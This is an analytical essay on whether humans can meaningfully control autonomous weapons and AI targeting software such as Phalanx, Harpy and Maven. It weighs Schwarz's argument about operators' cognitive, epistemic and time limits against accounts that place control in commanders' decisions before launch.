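# Human control of autonomous weapons and the limits of operators' attention and speed

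## Autonomous weapons and what human control would have to include

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and rockets. They drew little dispute until around 2013, when campaigners began to call for a ban and the subject reached the United Nations. Hardly anyone in the debate argues for weapons wholly outside human control, but participants disagree about what that control consists of. Whether a person can control such a weapon depends partly on the person's own limits, which official statements tend to pass over. People tire, lose track of what a machine is doing and need time to think, while the machines are fast.

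### Three systems and a definition

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a threat, then assess whether it has killed the target. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of shooting. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that at least 30 countries own supervised defensive systems of this general type. Horowitz and Scharre write that people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching it so that they can switch it off.

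Harpy is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it in the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and attacks them. IAI presents it as an advantage that the crew can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

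The Maven Smart System, by contrast, is software and does not fire weapons. The American company Palantir makes it, and the US military uses it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and propose a unit and a munition for each strike. Officers supposedly review every target before anyone orders a strike. Palantir says that the software does not decide on the use of lethal force and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, a news report by the Croatian site tportal.

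*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international bodies. The most usable comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can perform two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it, without human intervention. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so even simple systems can qualify. Phalanx in its automatic mode and Harpy both do. Maven does not, because it is a targeting decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person.

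Several governments have used narrower definitions. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons already in use that work within tight limits of place and time, which probably include Phalanx. France reserved the term for future weapons with no link to the chain of command, and Britain for systems that can understand "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon can do. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a state with such a high threshold can renounce autonomous weapons without giving up the ones now under development. This is a good objection and the main reason to prefer the Red Cross wording.

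That definition separates weapons that can attack without a person from those that cannot, but it leaves open whether the person who is present controls anything. With Maven, the software has sorted the evidence and ranked the candidate targets by the time an officer looks at one. If the officer has little time for each target and nothing else to go on, the approval may add very little. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

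### The person and the loop

Much of the debate uses three terms that Kakko (2022) sets out in a table in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each attack, on the loop if the system attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if the person can do neither after activation. An officer who approves Maven's targets is in the loop, while the crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop. Harpy's crew appears to be out of the loop from launch, since IAI sells the weapon as "fire and forget".

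These positions describe procedure and wiring, and a person can occupy any of them without controlling the result. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, gives an example in its briefing for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). An operator presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is formally in the loop, since no weapon fires until the button is pressed. Kakko describes a similar case in which a person sits before a screen and answers yes or no to a machine's suggestions. The person will keep answering yes if they have no reason to doubt the machine.

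Relying on machines may not by itself destroy human control. Horowitz and Scharre compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about that aircraft comes from sensors and computers, and the pilot may have only seconds to decide. Yet they hold that the pilot is in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the general situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful and appropriate. They say the same of some weapons that nobody can recall after launch, provided that trained operators understand how the weapon behaves and its limits. If they are right, a person out of the loop may have more control than a person in it, so whether someone is in the loop is a poor measure of human control.

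### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners used a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which came out of a British argument. In 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal under certain conditions. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements. Someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing. Article 36 instead asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements: adequate information for the operator and the planners, a positive action by an operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

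UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed in 2014 that people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks," and that the shorter phrase could as easily mean control over weapon systems or over their critical functions. The difference is large, because a commander who decides where and when to release a weapon controls it in one sense but may still know nothing about the third or fourth thing it strikes.

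Horowitz and Scharre worried that "meaningful human control" would become a platitude without a definition, and they tried to base one on how soldiers already use weapons. Their definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful, and that designers have tested the weapon and instructors have trained the operators well enough for effective control. They rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, which wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of breaking off the attack. They replied that a thrown stone cannot be called back either, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult.

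A year later, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote the briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable and that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not count as control. From these they derive four elements, which have become a convenient checklist. The earlier proposals match them only in part.

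| Condition | Article 36, 2013 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Roff and Moyes, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictable system | Only indirectly: knowledge of the weapon's effects | Tested design and trained operators | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology |
| An informed user | Target area, reason for each suggested target, mission aims, effects | Enough about target, weapon and context to judge lawfulness | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the context |
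| Time to intervene | A positive human action to start the attack | No duty to be able to abort after launch | Timely action and a potential for timely intervention |
| Accountability | For those who assess the information and carry out the attack | A purpose that the other components serve | Required, "to a certain standard" |

Only the row on time shows an open conflict. For Roff and Moyes, "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene. Article 36 (2016) asks for timely human judgement as well as action, and judgement is harder to hand to a machine. The comparison with a thrown stone is fair for a shell or a bomb, which a person aims at something and which lands soon afterwards. It is weaker for a weapon that circles for a long time looking for a target nobody has yet seen, because the facts behind the launch decision can go out of date. Roff and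 Moyes also say that a commander is less able to predict the outcome as the area and time increase.

For use on actual cases, the conditions turn into four questions about the person.

1. Did the person know enough? This covers the target, the surroundings and the weapon, and it takes in predictability, because nobody can be well informed about a machine that behaves erratically. Article 36 gives the case of a munition that homes in on the heat of a vehicle engine. A commander who releases it needs to know whether a tractor or a school bus is in the area as well.
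2. Did the person have enough time? What counts is the decision window, the time in which a human decision can still change the outcome. With Harpy the window seems to close at launch. With Phalanx it stays open while the gun is running, though perhaps not long enough to save any particular target.
3. Did the person have a real power to refuse? None of the lists states this separately, but it follows from the button example. Authority to say no is worth little to someone who never has grounds for saying it.
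4. Did the person count as responsible? Somebody identifiable must have to answer for the attack. The other questions bear on this one, because it is hard to hold people to account for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. An officer who has an hour but no information about the target is no better placed than one who has a full file and two seconds to read it, because the decision requires both information and time to consider it.

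One remaining difficulty in applying them is deciding where an attack begins and ends. Roff and Moyes want human legal judgement on each attack, made at the tactical level, so a general's order to clear a region would not suffice. They concede that the law sets no practical boundary on what counts as an "attack". One attack may involve several strikes on several objects, and the more objects a single approval covers, the less the person approving it can know about each.

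### Causal, legal and moral control

People who agree on every fact about a strike can still disagree about whether anyone controlled it, because "control" has at least three senses. Causal control means that the person could have changed the outcome. Legal control means that the people who planned and carried out the attack met their duties under the law of war. Moral control means that the decision was the person's own, in that they weighed the reasons and could have decided otherwise. Horowitz and Scharre make a similar distinction when they list controllability, accountability and moral responsibility as the problems that meaningful human control should solve.

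Three legal duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct force only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty to take precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians.

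A person can have control in one sense and lack it in another. The button-presser has complete causal control, since nothing fires without the press, but no moral control, and whether the strike was lawful depends on what other people checked beforehand. A pilot who knowingly bombs a clinic has causal and moral control but breaks the law. With a weapon like Harpy, a commander may have studied the area, satisfied every legal duty and made a decision that was fully his or her own, yet have no causal control for the rest of the flight.

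People disagree about how closely the legal and moral senses of human control are connected. On one view that Horowitz and Scharre report, meaningful human control only serves to ensure that attacks comply with existing law; on another, it is a further requirement, which a weapon could fail even if every strike it made were lawful. Article 36 holds that the law already contains the moral element. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so proportionality requires moral judgement, and Article 36 argues that the law draws its force from people who could break it and choose to comply. The argument is persuasive about proportionality but applies less to a gun firing at a missile over open sea, where there may be no civilians at risk. Where there are civilians, someone has to weigh the harm to them, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that an operator working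 inside an autonomous weapon system still can.

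## Schwarz's argument that the operator becomes part of the weapon system

Elke Schwarz teaches political theory at Queen Mary University of London and belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group whose strict standard Horowitz and Scharre rejected. She set out her doubts about human control in a 2018 post, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not adopt its contributors' views. Her 2021 paper, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, gives the argument in full. It seems to have the following steps.

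1. A complex technology is not a neutral tool. It changes what its users notice, what they aim at and what they count as a reason.
2. The operator of a weapon that relies on artificial intelligence is therefore not simply its controller but also one of its working parts.
3. A person has moral control over a killing only if she sees herself as a moral agent, knows enough to foresee the likely outcome, and decides by a process that is her own.
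4. Fast and highly autonomous systems push the people who work with them towards automatic reasoning and towards trusting the machine.
5. The operator cannot know enough about how the system reached its result, or about what its data leave out.
6. The system works too fast for the operator to intervene in time, and its predictions press her to act.
7. Training is unlikely to remove these limits, because the systems change too often for operators to learn them.

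Conclusion: it is doubtful that operators can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires.

### The neutral tool and the cognitive assemblage

Most people who debate autonomous weapons treat a weapon as an instrument that serves a purpose chosen by its user, who is responsible for the result. Schwarz calls this view instrumentalism and grants that it is reasonable for a rifle or a tank. It is also practical, since there is always somebody to hold responsible. She thinks it fails for technologies that change their users. Her example in the ICRC post is the telephone. A landline does little more than let two people talk at a distance, whereas a smartphone draws its owner's attention all day and has changed what people expect of one another, although hardly anyone buys one for that purpose.

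Schwarz describes such relations using a term from the literary theorist Katherine Hayles. A "cognitive assemblage" is a network of people and technical systems in which the decisions of each affect the others, partly without the people being conscious of it. Hayles's example is the digital assistant, which takes over some of its owner's remembering and route-finding and makes its users behave more alike. Schwarz treats an AI-enabled weapon as an assemblage of sensors, data networks, transmitters and hardware, together with the people who design and operate it. She concludes that the operator must count as "an interactive element" inside the system, not only as its controller. On this view the operator can still control something, but the system also acts on the operator and supplies part of the operator's idea of what deciding means.

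Schwarz's category of weapons includes even systems that cannot fire without a person, provided that software does much of the finding and choosing of targets. One is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let ground vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they now can by hand. Its software offers the crew a list of "objects of interest" and, the Army insists, cannot pull the trigger. Under the Red Cross definition, ATLAS in that form is a targeting decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Schwarz includes it because she thinks much of the moral difficulty lies in selecting the target, which happens before anyone fires. If her argument works, it also applies to an officer who uses Maven, whom most governments would describe as in control.

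### Three limits on one operator

Suppose an operator supervises software that searches drone video and telephone records. The software marks a pickup truck on a country road as an enemy supply vehicle, with 91 per cent confidence, and displays two buttons, accept and reject. The truck will reach a village within a minute.

The cognitive limit concerns how the operator thinks. Schwarz relies here on a briefing paper that the roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote for the UN talks in 2018. Sharkey distinguishes deliberative reasoning, which draws heavily on memory and suits weighty decisions, from automatic reasoning, which is quick and handles routine tasks. Automatic reasoning comes first, and people can override it by deliberating when something is new or difficult. They do so less often as the machines they work with become faster and more autonomous. When people reason automatically, they suppress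 doubt, fit scraps of information into a familiar story and fail to notice when expected evidence is missing.

Schwarz also cites automation bias and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's point that people attribute intentions to machines whose workings they cannot see, and come to treat the machine as the expert and themselves as novices. In the example, the operator has accepted eleven recommendations since the morning and has heard of no mistakes. With the label in front of her, she sees the crates in the truck as ammunition and does not notice that nobody in the picture carries a weapon.

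The operator is also limited in what she can know, which Schwarz calls an epistemic limit. This is partly because a neural network learns its own rules from examples, and even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular answer. Schwarz cites a network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It sorted the photographs by their background, because wolves tend to appear on snow and dogs on grass. Someone who saw only correct answers would have had no reason to suspect this. Schwarz also recalls that investigators needed years to work out why trading algorithms took 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes in 2010.

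The rest of the epistemic limit arises because software can work only with what someone has recorded and labelled. Schwarz writes that this is good enough for chairs, cats and birds, but much less so for friendship, enmity or social ties, which an operator may need to understand to tell an enemy from a bystander. The operator with the truck does not know whether the software reacted to the crates, the road or a phone in the cab that once called a fighter's number. The driver may be the fighter's cousin and sell vegetables, but the database probably has no way to record that.

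Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about the temporal limit in a 1960 article on which Schwarz draws throughout. He warned that if a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". A person with an off switch also needs the information to know when to use it. Schwarz adds that many military AI systems predict and recommend as well as describe, and that this creates a sense of urgency. The operator sees that the truck will soon reach the village, where a strike would endanger more people. Nobody has given her a reason to think that the truck must be destroyed today, but the display makes it seem that she must strike now or lose the chance.

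Schwarz confuses how fast a computer calculates with how soon a person must decide. A computer may calculate in nanoseconds, as she says, but the time available for a decision depends on the target and on the orders that people have given. The crew of Phalanx, which she cites, has only seconds because the missile is seconds away. If software finds an ammunition depot in a millisecond, however, the result can stay on a screen until the next day. Her best reply is that armed forces want these systems for their speed and are therefore unlikely to spend the time saved on reflection. That is a plausible prediction about armed forces, but it does not follow from the technology.

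### What a moral decision requires

Every human decision is made with limited attention, knowledge and time, so Schwarz needs an account of when these limits take away moral control. She uses the one in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which on her reading sets three conditions. The person must see herself as a moral agent among other people who have expectations of her. She must have adequate knowledge, including a reasonable idea of what will follow from her act. And the mechanism she uses to decide must be her own, which rules out duress and undue influence. Schwarz does not match her limits to these conditions one by one, but for the operator with the truck they would match as follows.

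| Condition of moral agency | Limit that threatens it | The operator with the truck |
|---|---|---|
| She sees herself as a moral agent | Mainly cognitive: she treats the machine as the authority | She thinks of "accept" as confirming the system's finding, not as deciding to kill |
| She has adequate knowledge and can foresee the outcome | Epistemic, made worse by lack of time | She does not know why the software marked the truck or who is in it |
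| The decision mechanism is her own | Cognitive and temporal | Habit and the approaching village settle the matter before she weighs it |

Little evidence supports the top row. Schwarz cites a 2017 study in which military personnel perceived autonomous weapons as having something like a mind and agency of their own. She calls it influential, but it is a master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen at Delft University of Technology.

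None of the three conditions is about time. An operator with seconds to act can meet all of them if she has prepared well, as Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot may have done, so speed is a problem when it keeps her from learning or weighing something. The knowledge condition is the hardest to meet, and legal control is difficult for the same reason. An operator who cannot find out who is in the truck also cannot do much to distinguish civilians from combatants, unless other people have already done it for her. Schwarz therefore separates the legal and moral questions more than her own argument allows.

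### How much she claims

Schwarz ends the paper by asking whether people can keep the level of control that a morally meaningful decision requires if they cannot readily understand or predict these systems, intervene in time or challenge their authority. She answers, "I am doubtful." She adds that the conditions for moral agency "cannot be ensured" with such weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody will ever meet them. She also grants that meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept because it protects a minimum of human involvement and helps people resist the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. In the ICRC post she asks only that nobody confuse the legal concept with the ability to remain a moral agent.

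Schwarz also fears that, over time, people who hand over hard decisions will get less practice in making them, and she writes that the result "may well be a de-skilling of moral faculties". An operator who confirms recommendations all day may lose the habit of asking whether someone ought to die. This is plausible, but the paper reports no study of operators whose moral judgement got worse. It does mention post-traumatic stress among drone operators, which is if anything evidence against de-skilling, since people who no longer felt the weight of killing would presumably suffer less from it.

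### Soldiers have always worked inside systems

If being part of a system takes away moral control, then most people who have fought in large modern armies had none. An artillery crew in 1916, for example, fired at coordinates that others had calculated, on a timetable that others had written, and rarely saw the people it killed. Schwarz's argument would then apply too broadly and would not identify anything specific to artificial intelligence. She partly concedes this in 2021, when she writes that people in technologically advanced armed forces have always been elements of the system and will become so to a much greater degree.

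Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, has supported the objection with examples. Schwarz and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, answer two of them in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). The first is CAPTOR, a naval mine that detects submarines by sound and attacks them without human action. They reply that the systems that worry them will choose targets on a much broader set of parameters. The second is reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing whom they are shooting at. Schwarz and Renic reply that these soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person. This second reply is a fair point against a machine that attacks by itself, but it is much weaker against the operator with the truck, who understands killing as well as any infantryman. To extend the argument to her, they would have to show that the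 system keeps her from using that understanding.

An earlier article, Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), comes closer to doing so. They object to "intensified systematization", meaning violence in which calculation, classification and optimisation for killing become paramount. They do not object to systems as such, since armies need organisation and the law of war consists of standard rules. Intensified systematization comes in degrees and does not require neural networks. In Vietnam, under a defence secretary who trusted numbers, the United States measured progress by the count of enemy dead, and its soldiers came to regard anyone in ordinary local dress as a potential adversary.

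Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in violence. In 1973, Kelman described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation means that a legitimate authority orders or tolerates the violence, and individuals leave the moral question to it. Routinisation breaks the work into procedure, which leaves fewer occasions for the question to come up. Dehumanisation removes the victims' standing as people and, over time, the killer's own sense of being someone who makes choices. Renic and Schwarz find all three in autonomous weapons. People defer to the machine because it seems neutral and superior, the operator concentrates on her task, and she sees the target as a pattern in data.

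Routinisation best describes the operator with the truck. Accepting the twelfth recommendation of the day is a step in a procedure, and nothing in the procedure prompts her to stop. Authorisation fits less well, because Kelman had in mind people and institutions that could give orders. The historical cases are also weak evidence about causes. Renic and Schwarz chose episodes that ended in atrocity or came near it, though they disclaim any moral equivalence between genocide and autonomous weapons. They do not compare these episodes with systematic operations that stayed within limits, so a reader cannot tell how much of the harm came from the system and how much from what the leaders wanted.

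Renic and Schwarz's material on American drone strikes partly supports Schwarz's argument and partly weakens it. An intelligence source told a reporter that analysts eventually stopped using their targets' names. But Renic and Schwarz note that the dehumanisation operated mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews stress the intimacy and strain of the work. They also quote Barack Obama, who said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms to make those involved step back, so someone inside the system could still see what it was doing and change it.

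Their appeal to degrees keeps the argument from proving too much, but it also means that control shrinks gradually as systematisation grows. They do not specify the point at which too little remains. The gun crew of 1916 and the operator with the truck differ only in degree, so the case against her system has to rest on how opaque it is and how fast it makes her work.

### Shaped by a system and still in control

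Training, rank and comrades all shape a soldier's judgement, yet nobody concludes that soldiers control nothing. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determined them, provided that the process behind the action is the person's own and responds to reasons. On that view, being part of an assemblage does not in itself take away an operator's control. She keeps control if a good reason against the strike, such as a child in the cab, would lead her to press "reject", but not if she would press "accept" regardless. Experiments on automation bias test something close to this by giving people wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch.

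The best answer available to Schwarz is her comparison of a machine with a commander. If a commander's orders put people with darker skin at greater risk, a subordinate who knows the commander's background and prejudices has some basis for challenging those orders. Schwarz refers to studies in which the software of self-driving vehicles recognised pedestrians with darker skin less reliably, and a targeting system might have a similar fault that its operator cannot see. On this answer, an influence threatens control when the operator can neither examine nor correct it.

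That is a strong point, but it also narrows her case. Doctors rely on blood tests without following the chemistry because they know roughly how often the tests are wrong and in which patients. Operators could rely on targeting software in the same way if they knew its error rate in conditions like their own. Schwarz and Renic reply that accuracy figures often come from settings nothing like a battlefield. Heller cites a detector that recognises weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty, and they trace the number to a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They are right to dismiss that figure, but an armed force could still measure error under realistic conditions, and whether a particular force has done so is an empirical question.

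By this stage, the argument hardly depends on the idea of a cognitive assemblage. The idea helps explain why an operator might not notice what is happening to her, but the damage comes from opacity and haste, which would do as much harm to someone using a neutral tool.

### The empirical steps and the case of training

The conditions of moral agency are philosophical, so experiments cannot refute them. The claim that technology is not neutral is partly a way of looking at things, although anyone can check the examples behind it. The three limits are empirical and vary from weapon to weapon. Researchers can measure how often operators catch a wrong recommendation, what they know about their system's errors and how many seconds they have. The results for a gun that defends a ship against missiles will not hold for a staff choosing which bridges to bomb next week. These premises therefore cannot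 support a single verdict on all AI-enabled weapons, though Schwarz words her conclusion as if they could.

Schwarz allows that training, expertise and extensive experience with a particular system might overcome the cognitive limit. She doubts it because operators rely on mental models, their working pictures of how the machine behaves. Following the defence researchers Richard Breton and Éloi Bossé, she holds that people can intervene meaningfully in an automated process only when they recognise features that match a model in their long-term memory. Such models take time to build, while AI systems depend on frequent updates and fine-tuning, so an operator's model may describe an earlier version of the system.

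Schwarz has since suggested, in *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, a submission to the House of Lords in April 2023, that an AI weapon might need fresh testing as often as every day. In *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), she gives an estimate that drone systems need updates every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, and expects AI systems to need them more often.

Schwarz's reason is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. Many updates do not change the behaviour that matters to an operator. When one does, the armed force can explain the difference, retrain its operators and keep the old version running until they are ready. Schwarz also gives no estimate of how long relearning takes, so we cannot tell whether six weeks is too short. She could answer that an army at war will not hold back an improvement while its operators catch up,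 and that the enemy will take advantage if it does. The 2024 post makes the related point that proper evaluation takes time, which is scarce in war. These pressures make good training unlikely in a fast-moving conflict, but not impossible, because commanders can set other priorities.

Training can teach operators to distrust a label and recognize the software's usual mistakes, but it cannot tell them who is in a particular truck or give them more time to decide. Schwarz could have stressed this simpler weakness more.

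### From doubt to denial

Since 2021 Schwarz has stated her conclusion more strongly. She told the Lords that her three limits "eradicate" the human ability to make appropriate moral decisions with autonomous weapons. In her chapter "Engineering Moral Failure?" (in Bächle and Bareis, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, 2025), she writes that it is "not possible" to exercise moral responsibility meaningfully in an accelerated, AI-enabled chain of attack. She cites her 2021 paper as support, but there she said only that she was doubtful. Her later work adds examples and history but no finding that shows this is impossible, so her earlier wording is better supported.

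Other revisions improve the case by narrowing it. In her evidence to the Lords, Schwarz writes that nobody can responsibly use autonomous weapons in highly dynamic battlegrounds or against human targets, which leaves room for other uses. In the 2025 chapter she sets aside Phalanx and similar defences against incoming threats, and focuses on software that itself works out what should count as a target and then makes the lethal decision. Setting those defences aside removes the clearest example of machine speed in the 2021 paper, so the argument now rests mostly on the epistemic limit.

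Schwarz adopts the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that people whose institutions have diminished their moral agency still share responsibility, because they helped to make themselves into people who can plead ignorance. The operator who accepts the strike on the truck therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that she left her thinking to the system. This is hard to reconcile with the word "eradicate", since a person who shares responsibility for losing her judgement must have had some power to keep it. Schwarz also uses the term "agency laundering" for inserting technology into one's decisions in a way that obscures who is responsible for them.

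Much of Schwarz's recent writing is about more than the single operator. In the 2024 post she extends her worry to targeting decision-support systems and the money behind them. She reports that venture capital funds have put some 130 billion dollars into military technology start-ups since 2021 and expect large returns quickly. She also thinks armed forces will probably move from recognising targets to discovering them, with software marking people as suspicious when nobody was looking for them. The truck may be such a case. The operator judges whether it is a valid target, but she noticed it only because the software picked it out, and she sees none of the trucks the software passed over.

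Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using such a system could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. In *Elke Schwarz*, an interview in Tank, Schwarz goes further and says that AI-enabled weapons have led to "a greater tolerance for violence". That may be true, but establishing it would require comparing how armed forces behaved with and without these weapons.

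Her remedy has also changed, and she now wants armed forces to ask when they should not use AI at all, a question more for governments and commanders than for the person at the screen. Yet she does not accept that governments and commanders can supply the missing control in advance. In the 2025 chapter she criticises the shift of control from the person who pulls the trigger to those who design, set up and supervise the system. She and Renic also doubt that programming a weapon amounts to deciding to kill when nobody can foresee its particular attacks. But commanders who decide not to use a weapon also do so before anyone activates it, so she must think they can still judge well at that point.

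## The reply that control can be exercised before a weapon is activated

An operator may have only seconds to judge a target, but the commander who authorised the mission may have had days. Commanders can study the area, ask what the weapon tends to mistake for its target, and decide not to launch. If they judge well, people may control an attack that nobody watches, and the operator's slow reactions matter much less. Defenders of this reply can accept most of what Schwarz says about people at screens, because they rely on the commander's decision before launch.

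### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, as Schwarz does. On that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as part of that process and turn the theory into two conditions, tracking and tracing, that engineers and armed forces can design for.

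Tracking means that the weapon's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan switches on the Wimbledon final, sees Federer win and turns the television off. Federer does win that day, but she saw last year's match, which the broadcaster was showing because rain had stopped play. Her belief is true only by luck, since she would have held it even if he had lost. In the same way, a weapon that hits only lawful targets by luck does not meet the tracking condition. If a commander wants no attack where children are present, the system must detect children when they are there, not report them when they are absent, and change its behaviour accordingly. The network that told wolves from dogs by the snow fails, because it would call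 a dog on snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work by probability, but do not say how reliable they must be.

Tracing bases a person's responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, yet he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups. At least one person among those who design, program or deploy the weapon must be able to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The requirement is partly meant to prevent bad attacks, since someone who knows both things has a reason to stop one beforehand.

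Neither condition requires a person to be close to the attack in time or space. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics such as Peter Asaro, who wants someone to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, missiles that home on radar generally lock on to the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If Harpy is no better, it fails the tracking condition when the commander wants to destroy air-defence radars near an airport, because it would attack the airport's radar just as readily. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to meet the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control on a road closed to them. Likewise, if all the radars in an area belong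 to enemy air defences, Harpy will attack only what the commander has reason to attack.

Tracing then depends on whether anyone has made sure of this. A commander who knows Harpy's weakness, has checked the area and accepts responsibility satisfies the condition. The condition fails, and nobody is in control, if the engineers know the weakness but consider the weapon's use to be the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. This can happen even when everyone is acting in good faith.

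Like the pilot who knowingly bombs a clinic, a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a city has control in this sense, because what the weapon does fits his reasons, even though they are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they attacked without supervision in unstructured surroundings. They left open the possibility that later weapons might meet it, given better technology, better institutions and suitable missions.

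### Extending the will or offloading it

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026, published online in November 2025) and argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. He thinks the tracking condition sets too high a standard for machines. An office thermostat has no information about a visiting colleague whose illness makes a cold room dangerous, yet its owner controls it, and if the colleague falls ill, the fault lies with the owner who forgot to change the setting. Wood adds that the law requires the people who use weapons, not the weapons themselves, to respond to reasons. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that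 control requires a person in the policy loop.

People can set such rules partly through the hardware. A weapon with one grenade cannot bring down a tower block, and one with a range of five miles cannot hit a city fifty miles away. People can also limit where and when the weapon is used, to keep it away from things its sensors cannot distinguish from its target. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, sound and vibration sensors that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Using it beside a building site would probably be unacceptable. Using it over farmland might be acceptable at night, when the farmers have gone home but enemy tanks are still in the field. Finally, people can adjust the target settings by requiring matching readings from several sensors, raising the confidence threshold for an attack, loading a list of protected markings, or switching off a vibration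 sensor that is useless on soft ground.

Wood calls a weapon used like this "will-extending". Someone has decided to destroy every armoured vehicle in a particular map square, and the machine carries out that decision. With a "will-offloading" system, the person leaves part of the decision to the machine. His main example is targeting decision-support software. The officer sees the software's recommendation first, so it influences everything she thinks afterwards, and if she trusts it more than herself, she stops using her own judgement. On this view, Harpy's crew may have more control than an officer who approves targets in Maven. Wood and Schwarz both distrust the judgement of the person at the screen, but Wood trusts the person who plans the attack.

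Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets the parameters of support software is doing the same thing as a commander who sets a weapon's limits. He replies that the commander has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, knowing that he will soon lose control of it. A conscientious commander will do this, but the weapon does not ensure it. A hurried commander may accept whatever area, hours and target settings the planning software proposes, and so offload his will onto that software before he launches the weapon. Wood also grants that some support software does not have this effect. The distinction is therefore more useful for describing how people use a system than for sorting systems into two classes.

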